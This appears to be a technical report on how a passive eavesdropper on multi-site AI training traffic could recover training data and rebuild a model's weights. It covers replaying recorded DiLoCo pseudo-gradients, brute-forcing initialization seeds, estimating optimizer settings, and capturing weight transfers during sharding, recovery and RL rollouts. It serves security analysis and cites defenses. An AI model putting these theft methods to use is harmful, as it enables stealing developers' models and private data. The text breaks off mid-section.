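# What intercepted gradient and synchronization traffic reveals about AI models

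## What do sites send each other when they train one model together?

Multi-site training means training a single AI model on computers in two or more separate places, which may be neighboring buildings or data centers a thousand kilometers apart. Each site does a share of the work, and the sites keep the model's current state consistent by repeatedly sending each other large numerical messages throughout the run. Every message depends on the model, the training data or both, so someone who records the messages in transit may learn things the developer meant to keep private. These could range from the model's size and the timing of the run to passages of the training data or the finished model itself.

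Developers spread training runs across sites because single locations no longer supply enough electricity and cooling. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join clusters in different regions (an accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, most often a GPU). Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. They expect the next generation to need millions of GPUs and sites more than 200 kilometers apart.

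### A single training step

A language model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers written θ, and its architecture, a fixed recipe for combining the weights with a text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training produces the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

Training improves θ in small steps. In each one the computers take a batch, meaning a set of examples from the training data, and measure the model's error on it. Then they compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and amount by which changing it would change the error on that batch. Finally they move each weight a little against its gradient. If g is the gradient and γ the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step, the simplest rule is

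θ ← θ − γg

A model with one weight w illustrates this. It predicts w·x for an input x, and the right answer is y. If w = 1, x = 3 and y = 6, the prediction is 3 and the squared error is 9. The gradient is 2x(wx − y), which here is −18. With a learning rate of γ = 0.01, the weight moves from 1 to 1.18, closer to the correct value of 2. The training example, x and y, appears in the formula for the gradient. A real gradient has billions of entries and mixes many examples, but each entry still depends on the data in the same way.

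In practice, developers use a more elaborate rule, usually AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight (one of its recent gradients and one of their squares) and uses them to scale that weight's step. These averages take up memory. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per weight for a common setup, or almost 8 tebibytes for a model with 535 billion weights. One NVIDIA B200 chip holds 185 gibibytes, so even within one building developers have to split, or shard, the model across many chips. Two of the 16 bytes hold the working copy of the weight and two hold its gradient, so a complete gradient for that model takes up about 1.07 terabytes, as does a complete working copy of the weights.

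### Gradients at every step

The most direct way to use several sites is data parallelism. Every site holds the same θ and takes a different part of the batch. Since the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, k sites with equal shares can compute their own gradients g_1 to g_k and average them:

g = (g_1 + … + g_k) / k

The sites combine their gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the machines' numbers and gives each machine the total. Apart from rounding, the result is the gradient that one large site would have computed for the whole batch. All sites then apply the same update, so they hold the same weights again.

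A site usually runs many copies of the model side by side, and it would waste the long link to send each copy's gradient over it. NVIDIA, in *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*, describes the usual remedy, hierarchical all-reduce:

1. Inside each site the machines add up their gradients, in such a way that each machine ends with the site's total for one slice of the weights (a reduce-scatter).
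2. Each machine contacts its counterpart at the other site, the one with the same slice, and the two form the total over both sites (an all-reduce).
3. Inside each site the machines pass the finished slices round until each has all it needs (an all-gather).

Only step 2 uses the long link. Each site sends the sum of the gradients from all the data it processed in that training step, and individual machines' gradients stay within the site.

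NVIDIA tried training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, across two data centers. It divided 3,072 GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 kilometers apart, with a signal round trip of 21 milliseconds. Together, the two sites ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same total number of GPUs. At two bytes per number, a gradient for a model of this size is 680 gigabytes, and a two-site all-reduce sends about that much in each direction at every step. NVIDIA's software splits the exchange into chunks and sends them while the GPUs are still computing, which hides most of the delay.

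When only two sites take part in an all-reduce, someone who records the traffic in both directions can work out what each site contributed. Let a and b be the totals for some slice at sites A and B. In the standard procedure, site B sends b to site A for half of the slices, and site A adds a and sends back a + b. The sites swap roles for the other half. The recording contains both b and a + b, so subtracting gives a. The summing hides only the contributions of individual machines within each site.

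In Meta's production runs, machines in different buildings send each other both summed gradients and model weights. Li and colleagues describe a sharded form of data parallelism, in which each machine stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the others shortly before it needs them. Meta runs this scheme across buildings, and the network between them carries 11.3% of the run's total traffic. In a variant that Li and colleagues consider for longer distances, each building keeps a complete set of weights, so only gradients have to cross. Both variants send the numbers without loss of precision, because Meta rules out lossy methods that might complicate its machine-learning teams' work.

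### Pseudo-gradients after many local steps

Exchanging hundreds of gigabytes at every step requires an expensive link. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in which sites train on their own for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. The method has two nested loops. Let k be the number of sites and H the number of local steps between exchanges.

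The inner loop runs at every site i separately and sends nothing to the others:

1. Site i starts from the shared weights θ. Call this starting point θ_before.
2. It takes H ordinary training steps on its own part of the data, using an inner optimizer, AdamW. Call the result θ_after; it differs from site to site.
3. It computes its pseudo-gradient, the distance it has traveled, with the sign reversed:

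Δ_i = θ_before − θ_after

The outer loop joins the sites together again:

4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients:

Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) / k

5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which in its common form reads

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

6. Every site receives or computes the new θ, and the next round begins.

Here η is the outer learning rate. The momentum, v, is a list with one entry per weight, all starting at zero. It holds a sum of the Δ from earlier rounds, in which older rounds count for less. The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly a round's contribution fades. One pass through all six steps is a synchronization round.

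Step 3 computes Δ_i as before minus after so that it has the same sign as a gradient and the outer optimizer can subtract it like one. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference as after minus before, but the algorithm is the same once the sign is flipped to match.

If a site takes a single local step (H = 1) with the simple rule from above, then θ_after = θ_before − γg_i, so the pseudo-gradient Δ_i = γg_i is an ordinary gradient times a constant. Douillard and colleagues point out that DiLoCo then becomes data parallelism. With more local steps of the same kind, Δ_i is γ times the sum of H gradients, each taken at slightly different weights. AdamW makes Δ_i differ further from a plain gradient, because it rescales every entry by its running averages and also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Charles and colleagues (2025),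 in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, stress that each site keeps its inner optimizer's state, including these averages, from one round to the next, so a recording of normal rounds does not contain it.

The method gives up little in quality. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights at eight simulated sites for 128 rounds of 500 steps, after 24,000 steps of conventional pretraining. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation, and the sites communicated 500 times less. Stretching H to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9% relative to an exchange every 50 steps. The saving comes entirely from frequency: Δ_i still has exactly as many entries as θ, so in plain DiLoCo each message is as large as a full gradient, and somebody tapping the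 line gets fewer messages of the same size. (Later variants also compress them.)

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) later extended this approach in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, dividing the model into 24 fragments and synchronizing one at every step, so that each fragment was synchronized once every 24 steps. The sites, which the team calls learners, keep computing while a fragment is in transit. For a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, the team reports that this needs two orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. The average score on text benchmarks was 69.8, compared with 70.1 for the ordinary method. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, far fewer than the model in NVIDIA's test, but the gap in quality did not widen as the models grew.

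The system's central part, the syncer, collects fragments of each learner's weights, carries out the outer step and returns updated fragments. It is split into pieces, one for each learner. If each piece is located with its learner, the long-distance link carries pseudo-gradients to be averaged. If the syncer is elsewhere, the link carries fragments of the actual weights. At each step, the learners also report how many steps they have taken and how many tokens they have processed since the last update of each fragment. These reports are tiny compared with the rest of the traffic, but an eavesdropper who could read them would have an exact log of the run's progress without having to calculate anything.

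### Activations and backward signals

Data parallelism and DiLoCo give each site a full copy of the model, while pipeline parallelism splits the model across sites. Each layer of a language model takes the output of the layer before it, so a developer can place the early layers at site A and the later ones at site B.

Site A runs its layers on a text x and sends site B the resulting activation h, the model's internal representation of the text as a list of intermediate values for every token. Site B runs the remaining layers and computes the error L by comparing the prediction with the right answer. B then computes the gradients for its own weights and sends back ∂L/∂h, the gradient of the error with respect to the activation. A needs this backward signal to compute the gradients for its own layers by the chain rule. In pure pipeline training, neither the weights nor their gradients need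 to leave the site they belong to. The sites repeat this exchange for each microbatch (a small portion of the batch) at each place where the pipeline crosses between sites.

The size of a gradient message depends on the model's dimensions, regardless of how much text is in the batch, while an activation message also grows with the number of tokens. In the formulas that Li and colleagues give, the gradient of one layer of a Llama-style model has 4d² + 3df entries, where d is the width of the model and f is the width of the layer's feed-forward part. An activation message has d entries per token. With d = 8,000 and f = 32,000, one layer's gradient has about 1.02 billion entries, and the activation for a sequence of 8,000 tokens has 64 million. These size differences remain visible when the traffic is encrypted, because encryption does little to hide a message's length.

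The kind of traffic that crosses a long link depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that data parallelism works better for dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, but the machines still have to synchronize gradients for all of them. This traffic grows with the number of experts, and running the pipeline between buildings becomes the better option. Earlier work at Microsoft and at universities generally favored pipelines for distant sites, and NVIDIA lists both methods as suitable. Other ways of dividing a model, such as splitting single layers across chips, require such frequent exchanges that Meta confines them to one zone within a building.

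### Who is listening, and what can they read?

A passive eavesdropper records the traffic between sites but neither alters it nor takes part in the training. This eavesdropper is in a weaker position than the attacker assumed in most research on gradient leakage. That research grew out of federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train a model together, and the assumed attacker is usually the central server. The server knows the current weights because it sends them out. An eavesdropper has only the traffic from the tapped line and any public information, such as the architecture or a published model from which the run started. In the example with one weight, the gradient gives the equation 2x(wx − y) = −18, which has three unknowns for someone who knows only the gradient and two for someone who also knows w.

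An eavesdropper who can read the traffic gets exact numbers for everything described so far. This is possible if the operator never encrypted the traffic, or if the eavesdropper has broken the encryption or stolen the keys. A key stolen months after the run may still decrypt traffic recorded during it. If the encryption holds, the eavesdropper sees only the length, timing and direction of the messages, and drawing conclusions from these is called traffic analysis.

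Intercepted traffic could realistically be readable, because training software often makes encryption between machines optional. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* describes a typical case. Amazon's cloud service runs training jobs inside a private network by default, but customers must turn on encryption between the machines themselves, which can increase training time and cost. The effect on time depends on how much the machines communicate, so developers of large models have a reason to leave encryption off. This setting applies to rented machines in a cluster, so it does not show that any laboratory's link between cities is unencrypted. The operator of a long link can encrypt everything sent over it, whatever the training software does.

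AWS adds that distributed training usually transmits information about the model, such as weights, and not the training dataset. This is right about the format of what is sent, at least for data parallelism, but it is less reassuring about the data itself, because a gradient is computed from training examples.

| Message | When it crosses | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Every step | Training examples in the batch; how the weights are about to change |
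| Pseudo-gradient | Every H steps | How far the weights moved in the round; fainter traces of the data |
| Activation | Every microbatch, toward later layers | The text in process |
| Backward signal | Every microbatch, toward earlier layers | The right answers; something about the later layers |
| Weights | Every step in some sharded schemes, otherwise at particular moments | The model itself |
| Step and token counts | Alongside updates, in some systems | Progress of the run and amount of data |
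| Any of these, encrypted | At the same times | Size of the model and rhythm of the run |

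## Can an eavesdropper rebuild the weights by adding up the updates?

Suppose an eavesdropper records every synchronization round of a DiLoCo run, in both directions, and can read the recording. At the end of each round, every site calculates the new shared weights from the old weights, the outer momentum, the outer optimizer's settings and the pseudo-gradients the sites have just exchanged. The training data affect this calculation only through the pseudo-gradients. An eavesdropper with the same starting weights and update rule can therefore repeat the calculation on the recorded pseudo-gradients and get the same weights as the sites after every round.

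Nobody has published an experiment that rebuilds a model from covertly tapped traffic between training sites. The derivations and figures below, from the formula for the final weights to the storage estimates, are original to this report and apply ordinary algebra and arithmetic to published update rules.

### From recorded updates to final weights

Number the rounds from 1 to T. Let θ_0 be the starting weights and Δ_t the average of the sites' pseudo-gradients in round t. With these indices, DiLoCo's outer step reads

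v_t = μv_{t−1} + Δ_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η(Δ_t + μv_t)

Every round subtracts one outer step from the weights, so the final weights are the starting weights minus the sum of all the steps:

θ_T = θ_0 − η[(Δ_1 + μv_1) + (Δ_2 + μv_2) + … + (Δ_T + μv_T)]

The sites do not send each other the momentum v, which might seem to be a gap in the recording. But v starts at zero, as the pseudocode in *SNOO* (2025), a paper on this outer optimizer, makes explicit. After that it changes only when a new Δ arrives. Working forward from v_0 = 0 gives v_1 = Δ_1, then v_2 = Δ_2 + μΔ_1, and in general

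v_t = Δ_t + μΔ_{t−1} + μ²Δ_{t−2} + … + μ^{t−1}Δ_1

The momentum is therefore a function of the recorded pseudo-gradients and one setting, μ. Substituting it into the sum and collecting terms gives

θ_T = θ_0 − η(c_1Δ_1 + c_2Δ_2 + … + c_TΔ_T), where c_t = (1 − μ^{T−t+2}) / (1 − μ)

With μ = 0.9, the last round has a weight of 1.9 and rounds from long ago have a weight of almost 10, because momentum keeps applying their updates in later rounds. The recording contains everything on the right-hand side except θ_0, η and μ.

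The sum is even simpler in some systems. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of DiLoCo without outer momentum, in which the new weights are the old ones minus η times the average of the exchanged updates. The sites compress the updates, but they apply the same compressed numbers that they send. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the syncer weights each learner's contribution by its token count times its tokens per step. An eavesdropper who can read the learners' reports of these counts can calculate the same weighted average.

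### An example with two weights

Suppose a model with two weights starts at (2, 1) and is trained at sites A and B for three rounds, with η = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The second and third columns show the pseudo-gradients the sites exchange, and the rest follows from the update rule.

| Round | From A | From B | Average Δ | Momentum v | Outer step η(Δ + μv) | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, −0.4) | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.6, −0.3) | (1.4, 1.3) |
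| 2 | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.25) | (1.0, 1.05) |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.175) | (0.75, 0.875) |

An eavesdropper who records the second and third columns can calculate the next three. The outer steps add up to (1.25, 0.125), and subtracting this from the starting weights, (2, 1), gives (0.75, 0.875), the weights that both sites hold at the end. An eavesdropper who did not know the starting weights and assumed (0, 0) would get (−1.25, −0.125), which is off by exactly the starting weights.

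### The nearest experiments

*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a group at MIT, shows that the replay works, though with the operator's cooperation. The system was designed to make backup copies of a model during training without interrupting the GPUs. Data-parallel training already sends everything such a copy needs over the network. A network switch duplicates the summed gradients and sends them to separate machines without GPUs, which hold their own copy of the model and update it with AdamW. These machines run the ordinary training loop without the two passes that read training data and compute gradients.

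Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on nine models with up to 13 billion weights. In one test they trained an image classifier, ResNet152, for 500 steps, reloading the model from the copy at every second step. The training error followed the same curve as in an uninterrupted run. They also compared the weights and the optimizer's running averages after each step and found no difference to the eighth decimal place.

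The replay also takes little compute. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that keeping a copy of Llama 3 405B up to date would take 166,000 machine-hours. About 128 ordinary servers could do this over a 54-day training run.

An eavesdropper would lack several advantages that the copying machines have. Those machines start from the same model and know all the settings, and the training machines mark the packets that the switch should duplicate. The eavesdropper would also have to put the traffic back in order to match each number to the right weight, but Bhardwaj and colleagues do this using rules that an outsider could learn. PyTorch, the usual training software, packs the gradients into blocks of limited size, starting from the model's last layer, and NVIDIA's communication library sends them in a predictable sequence. An eavesdropper who knows the architecture and the software could use the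 same rules, though a developer's private architecture or modified software would make this harder.

Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that participants who send only changes to the weights have some protection even if an eavesdropper intercepts every one of their messages. In their experiment, eight participants trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. The monitored participant's final model classified 55–63% of test images correctly. The eavesdropper's copy was about 10% accurate, no better than guessing, when the eavesdropper started from zero and missed half the messages. Its accuracy reached 20–30% when the eavesdropper started from a real early version of the model, but only about 13% when the eavesdropper intercepted every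 message from the participant.

The reason is that this eavesdropper taps a single participant's uploads. It never sees the other seven participants' updates or the combined model that the server sends back, and it assumes that the server changed nothing. For an eavesdropper who catches every upload, Maity and Chakrabarti give the final expected squared error of the copy as

p(1 − p) · Σ‖r_k‖² + ‖(x_0 − x̂_0) + p · Σr_k‖²

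Here x_0 is the participant's starting model, x̂_0 is the eavesdropper's guess at it, and p is the chance that the server picks this participant in a given round. The term r_k is the error in the eavesdropper's guess at the changes it could not see in round k. Someone who records all the traffic between all the sites has no such changes to guess, so every r_k is zero and the formula reduces to ‖x_0 − x̂_0‖², the squared error in the starting weights. The example with two weights gave the same result, so the protection that Maity and Chakrabarti found depends on the eavesdropper missing some traffic or not knowing the starting weights.

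Two other studies of eavesdropping on federated learning target the model that one participant would have trained alone. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (Driouich and Neglia, 2022) reconstructs this model as a step toward learning about the participant's data. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) proves that a passive eavesdropper can reconstruct it exactly for least-squares regression, a much simpler kind of model, if the updates involve no randomness. The method takes the shared model's weights as an input, so it does not show how to obtain them.

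### Unknown starting weights

When the sites exchange pseudo-gradients, an eavesdropper most needs the starting weights. The outer step depends on Δ and v but not on the current weights, so each round moves the eavesdropper's copy and the real model by the same amount. Any error in the copy's starting weights therefore stays the same size until the end of the run.

Weight decay, AdamW's slight shrinking of the weights at each step, does not help the eavesdropper, although it reduces the influence of a model's starting weights. In DiLoCo, the sites apply it during their local steps, as *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) shows in pseudocode for the single-site version. The pseudo-gradient each site sends therefore already includes the shrinkage of the real weights. The eavesdropper subtracts that shrinkage from the copy, but this does not shrink the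 copy's own error.

The outcome is different if the sites send ordinary gradients at every step. The eavesdropper then has to run AdamW on the recording, as the MIT system does, and this includes the weight decay. With learning rate γ and weight decay λ, one step is

θ_t = (1 − γλ)θ_{t−1} − γ · (scaled average of recent gradients)

The second term depends only on the recorded gradients, so it is the same for the real model and the copy. The first term multiplies any difference between them by 1 − γλ. After many steps, the share of the starting error that remains is the product of these factors:

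(1 − γ_1λ)(1 − γ_2λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) uses the same product to describe how much a model's random starting weights still contribute to its current ones, and gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. With that λ and a learning rate that averages 0.00015, each factor is about 0.999985. After 200,000 steps the product is about 0.05, so 5% of the error remains. At the same average rate, 47% would remain after 50,000 steps and about 0.2% after 400,000. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) expresses the same idea as a timescale, 1/(γλ), over which AdamW averages its updates. Here the timescale is about 67,000 steps, so a run of 200,000 steps lasts about three timescales.

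Bergsma and colleagues treat this as an approximation for a model in training, because the updates themselves depend on the weights. For the eavesdropper's error, the product is exact apart from rounding, because the gradients come from the recording and the copy's mistakes cannot affect them. The product applies only to weights that are subject to decay. Developers often exempt some weights, such as the scale factors in normalization layers, but these usually start at a standard value like 1, which an eavesdropper could guess. Nobody has tested how well a language model works with 5% of its starting noise left over.

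The eavesdropper may also learn the starting weights. These are public if the run continues from a published model. The sites may send them to each other at the start of the run. Otherwise, each site can generate the same random weights from a shared seed, a number that determines a random-number generator's output, and so can anyone else who knows the seed and the initialization code.

A seed is often easy to guess, because researchers tend to pick small numbers and reuse them. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the seeds 1, 2, 3 and 4 in its experiments. Bergsma and colleagues used a single seed so that training runs with different learning-rate schedules would begin identically. These are research experiments, and the developer of a valuable model may be more careful. Even so, a 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, which a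 computer can try one by one.

The eavesdropper can use weight decay to recognize the right seed. Over a long run, weight decay removes most of the starting weights from the model, so the total recorded change, θ_T − θ_0, contains most of θ_0 with its sign reversed. The eavesdropper can generate one layer's starting weights from a guessed seed and compare them with that layer's total change. The right seed should give a clear negative correlation, while a wrong one should give a correlation near zero, typically around 0.001 for a layer with a million weights. The test only works if the eavesdropper knows the initialization code and the order in which the machines draw their random numbers. A developer can also make the search infeasible by drawing a long seed at random, since even 64 bits allow 18 billion billion values.

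### Unknown settings

For a DiLoCo run, the only optimizer settings the eavesdropper needs are the outer learning rate and momentum. The inner learning rate, its schedule and the other AdamW settings have already shaped the pseudo-gradients, so the replay does not use them.

Published values for the outer settings are similar. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) gives η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 as the published recipe, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports 0.8 and 0.9, with public code. The recipe changes when updates arrive late. Among the momentum-free settings that *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* tried for delayed updates, a rate of 0.1 worked best for models of both 10 million and 1 billion weights. The eavesdropper also needs the right form of the update rule. The nanochat paper's formula moves the weights by ηv, which is ordinary momentum and gives different steps from the Nesterov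 form above.

A wrong value significantly distorts the rebuilt weights. For example, using η = 0.8 in place of 0.7 makes the model's total movement 14% too long. But the eavesdropper can try many values with little computation. For a given μ, changing η only rescales the sum, so one pass through the recording is enough for every η. The eavesdropper can then build a copy of the model for each combination of η and μ and test how well it predicts ordinary text. The correct copy should do far better than the others.

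Raw gradients require more guessing, because the eavesdropper has to supply the learning rate for every step, the weight decay, and the rates at which AdamW's two averages fade. Developers mostly follow convention for these settings too. Bergsma and colleagues describe the usual learning rate schedule as a short warmup followed by a cosine-shaped decline to 10% of the peak, and they list GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama and Llama 2 among the models trained this way. They recommend a straight-line decline to zero instead. Either schedule takes only a few numbers to describe, including the number of steps, which the eavesdropper can count. Many developers also clip gradients, which means scaling them down when their overall size exceeds a limit. The eavesdropper can calculate that size from the recorded gradient, so only the limit is unknown.

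### A late start and rounding errors

An eavesdropper who starts recording in the middle of a run needs the weights at that point. Even with these, the momentum from earlier rounds is missing. Its influence on v fades by a factor of μ per round, so with μ = 0.9 less than 1% is left after 44 rounds. By then, however, it has pushed the real weights to a place the copy did not follow. If the missing momentum is v, the lasting error approaches

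ημ²v / (1 − μ)

For η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, this is 5.67 times v. If the pseudo-gradients were roughly constant at the time, it equals about eight rounds of movement, a small part of a 2,000-round run. In the two-weight example, someone who knew the weights after round 1 but assumed zero momentum would end at (0.9, 0.8) instead of the true values, (0.75, 0.875).

The eavesdropper can remove this error if the shared weights from two successive rounds become available. The difference between them is the outer step, and solving the update rule for the momentum gives

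v_t = [(θ_{t−1} − θ_t)/η − Δ_t] / μ

Rounding is a smaller problem. Computers round after each operation, so two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. These differences can grow in live training, because slightly different weights lead to different gradients, but they cannot affect the gradients in a replay. With 32-bit numbers, each operation is accurate to about 6 parts in 100 million, so 2,000 roundings add up to a relative error of roughly one part in 10,000 at worst. The MIT comparison between GPUs and ordinary processors is consistent with this, although it covered hundreds of steps, not hundreds of thousands. If the sites round their updates to 16 bits before sending them, the copy is no less accurate, because the sites have to apply the same rounded numbers to stay identical. The eavesdropper would still need to keep the running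 total at 32 bits, because at 16 bits many small updates would be lost to rounding.

### How much the eavesdropper has to store

When two sites train a model with a trillion weights and send each number at 16 bits (2 bytes), every exchange produces 2 terabytes of traffic in each direction. The table compares a DiLoCo run of 2,000 rounds, each with 100 local steps, to a run of 200,000 steps that exchanges gradients at every step.

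| | DiLoCo, 2,000 rounds | Gradients at each of 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic per direction, one exchange | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| Traffic per direction, whole run | 4 PB | 400 PB |
| Space for a running copy at 32 bits | 8 TB (weights and momentum) | 12 TB (weights and AdamW's two averages) |

An eavesdropper who can read the traffic as it arrives can add each update to a running copy of the weights and then delete the update. For DiLoCo, this takes enough storage for two copies of the model, or one if the outer optimizer has no momentum. The eavesdropper can also start the sum at zero and add the starting weights, θ_0, after obtaining them, because the outer steps do not depend on θ_0.

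Someone who records encrypted traffic in the hope of obtaining the keys later has to keep all of it. For the DiLoCo run, this is 8 petabytes across both directions, which fits on about 330 hard drives of 24 terabytes each. For the run with gradients at every step, it would be 800 petabytes, or more than 33,000 drives. DiLoCo makes a complete recording much easier to store, but the accuracy of a copy made from it is limited by how accurately the eavesdropper knows the starting weights.

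Some security planners want to keep such traffic off long-distance links. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, would confine every machine with direct access to a protected model's weights to an enclave within a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would stop the weights from leaving even if other defenses failed. The limit would also hold back full updates, since they are as large as the weights. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and the draft gives the speculative example of reinforcement-learning runs that synchronize their gradients this way once a day. It leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against such states, even with several encryptors in series.

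### How this differs from querying a finished model

Most research on stealing models concerns attackers who query a deployed model rather than add up intercepted updates. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes model extraction this way: an attacker sends the model many chosen queries, studies the answers and trains a substitute that behaves like it.

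Input gradients, which show how a model's answer would change if the input changed, can also speed up this kind of attack. Training sites exchange a different kind, gradients with respect to the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies services that return input gradients to explain a model's answers. For a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals the whole model. For a network with one hidden layer of h units, the paper proves that on the order of h log h queries are enough, under some conditions on the weights. Its algorithm moves along a line through the space of possible inputs and looks for points where the gradient jumps. Each jump marks where one hidden unit switches on or off, and the change in the gradient gives that unit's weights, up to their sign. Further queries then settle the signs.

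That proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to deeper ones. Accumulating updates works for any number of layers, because the eavesdropper does not have to infer the weights from the model's behavior. It also recovers the weights themselves at every round of the run, whereas a query attack usually produces an imitation of the finished model. But the eavesdropper needs a readable recording of the whole run and the right starting weights, while a query attacker needs only the access that customers have. Zhao and colleagues describe defenses that look for suspicious patterns in queries, which would not detect a passive eavesdropper because it sends no queries.

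## When do the weights themselves cross the link?

If the sites send each other the weights, an eavesdropper does not need to add up updates. This can happen when a site receives its first copy of the model, when a developer stores a backup elsewhere, when a site returns after a failure, and in some forms of sharded training. In reinforcement learning, it can happen throughout the run.

### First copies, backups and recovery

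Every site has to start a run with the same weights. Sites can generate random weights from a shared seed, but if the run continues from a private model, the developer has to get a copy to each site, and the network link is the obvious route.

Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the training state from which a run can resume. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the syncer saves the shared weights and the outer optimizer's state, while each learner saves its own weights and its inner optimizer's state. The paper does not specify where these files go. A developer who wants the run to survive the loss of a whole site needs a copy at another site, and sending it over the network exposes it to the eavesdropper. The syncer's checkpoint would give an eavesdropper who began recording mid-run the weights and outer momentum that the recording lacks.

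The same paper describes how a learner catches up after a long failure:

1. The returning learner connects to the syncer and waits for a fragment of updated weights, which arrives with a time stamp.
2. It sends the time stamp to a healthy learner and asks for a copy of that learner's state.
3. The healthy learner waits until it has seen the same time stamp, then sends all its weights and its inner optimizer's state.
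4. The returning learner stores any new fragments that arrive in the meantime and applies them once the copy is complete.

The copy is about three times the size of the model because it includes AdamW's two averages for every weight. The team expects some of these transfers to cover long distances and allows them up to a full synchronization cycle, which is 24 steps in its experiments. After a short interruption, a learner skips the procedure and catches up through the normal updates. New learners also need a full copy. In one set of experiments, the team simulated a day-night cycle in which spare computers temporarily raised the number of learners from 4 to as many as 16. A real run like this could send the complete weights many times.

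If the syncer and a learner are at different sites, the eavesdropper can collect the whole model without waiting for a failure, because the syncer returns all the weights in fragments over 24 consecutive steps. The fragments come from slightly different moments, but the learners also train with weights mixed in this way.

### Sharded weights

Fully sharded training, which Meta runs across buildings, also sends weights between sites at every step, because the machines fetch slices of the model from each other. If a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is split equally between two sites, each site sends the other 1 terabyte every time the machines gather the full set of weights. A recording of both directions during a single step contains the entire model. Keeping a complete set of slices at each site avoids this traffic, but each machine then has to store a larger slice.

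### Sending the current model to text generators

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many answers to each task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. One group of machines, the trainer, updates the weights, while another, the rollout machines, writes the answers.

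Writing the answers takes about four times as much computation as training, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). The answers do not depend on each other, so developers can put the rollout machines that write them wherever they find spare GPUs. These machines need an up-to-date copy of the model, so the trainer sends them new weights after every step or every few steps. The rollout machines send back the answers and their scores, and an eavesdropper who can read them gets this part of the training data as plain text.

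Sending the whole model each time is practical on a fast local network. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports sending a complete 1.6-terabyte model to the rollout machines in 3.9 seconds, within one cluster. Long-distance links are usually much slower. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a geographically distributed run in which sending a 62-gigabyte model took 14 minutes per round on average. Many systems therefore send only the weights that have changed.

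Companies already send weight updates between continents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from Cursor, describes a production run with rollout clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and reconstructed the weights. In some cases the rollout machines belong to another company. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* advertises a service in which the customer controls the trainer and Baseten distributes each checkpoint or set of changes to its own clusters.

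### Why so few 16-bit weights change

The trainer keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and rounds it to 16 bits for computation. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Around 0.012, a typical size for a language model's weight, neighboring values are about 0.00006 apart.

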